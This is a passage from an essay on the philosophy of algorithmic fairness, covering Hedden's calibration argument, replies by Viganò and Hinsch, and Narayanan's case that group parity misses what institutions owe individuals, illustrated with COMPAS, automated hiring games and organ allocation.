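Every comparison is unequal because room A has more clear cases, even though the rooms have equal shares of people who get heads. Hellman's ratio, the rate of false heads divided by the rate of false tails, is also unequal, at 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Of Hedden's eleven criteria, only calibration within groups is met. It requires that a score of, say, 60% correspond to a 60% chance of heads in both rooms.

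Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, not to what an institution does with them, and he accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness. The department's exam is calibrated in the version with a single cut-off, so its predictions could be fair by his standard even if its hiring was unfair. He would then consider changing the background conditions, or using different cut-offs for different groups, before altering the predictions. Critics of parity therefore can't cite him as an opponent of adjusting selection rates.

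In *People are not coins*, Eleonora Viganò and three colleagues replied that people differ from coins in a morally important way and that predictions about them need different fairness constraints, as Hertweck (2023), one of the four, reports. Hedden had already granted that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects how people behave and what data exist about them. One fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to prove that the criterion is not necessary in every case, but it leaves open whether the criterion is necessary where institutions helped create the differences between the groups, which is the kind of case defenders of parity usually have in mind.

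Hinsch proposes using both kinds of test in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*. A procedure avoids discrimination if its predictions are equally reliable in each group. Justice separately requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and fit a just overall distribution. The department's predictions are equally reliable across groups for the people it hires, but not for those it rejects. Of the people it rejects, 70% in group A are unqualified, compared with 45% in group B.

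### What an institution owes each person

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan, a co-author of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, objects to the emphasis on comparing groups. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still jail people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, often based on a score that defendants could hardly understand or challenge. A defendant's complaint about that doesn't depend on how the court treats anyone else.

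Hiring software is another example. Some employers have applicants answer set questions on video or play a game in which they pop virtual balloons, and let software score them. One such tool gave an applicant a considerably higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background of the video. Narayanan thinks that making people perform for a machine demeans them even if every group does equally well. Employers mostly use these tools for lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, but an audit of a single system can't reveal this pattern.

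If the department replaced its exam with the balloon game and hired 40 people from each group, it would satisfy demographic parity. It would still owe the 120 people it rejected a relevant test, an explanation and a way to appeal. Narayanan's argument therefore does not support any parity criterion, although he accepts such measures as diagnostics. Whether such complaints are about "fairness" or "justice" is a matter of terminology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A defender of parity can accept these complaints and still insist that group B has a further one when the same bad test rejects more of its members.

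The objection applies to welfare maximizers as well. Narayanan argues that when hospitals began to use algorithms to allocate transplant organs, saving the most lives or years of life came to count for more relative to other considerations, such as whether patients' choices had contributed to their illness, without much public debate. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one study found that vaccinating the most socially active people first would save far more lives than starting with the oldest. A government that followed that strategy might neglect a duty to protect its frailest citizens, and would reward people for having more contacts.

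Narayanan doesn't conclude that institutions should stop measuring harm. He praises a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk assessment can identify people that dangerous.
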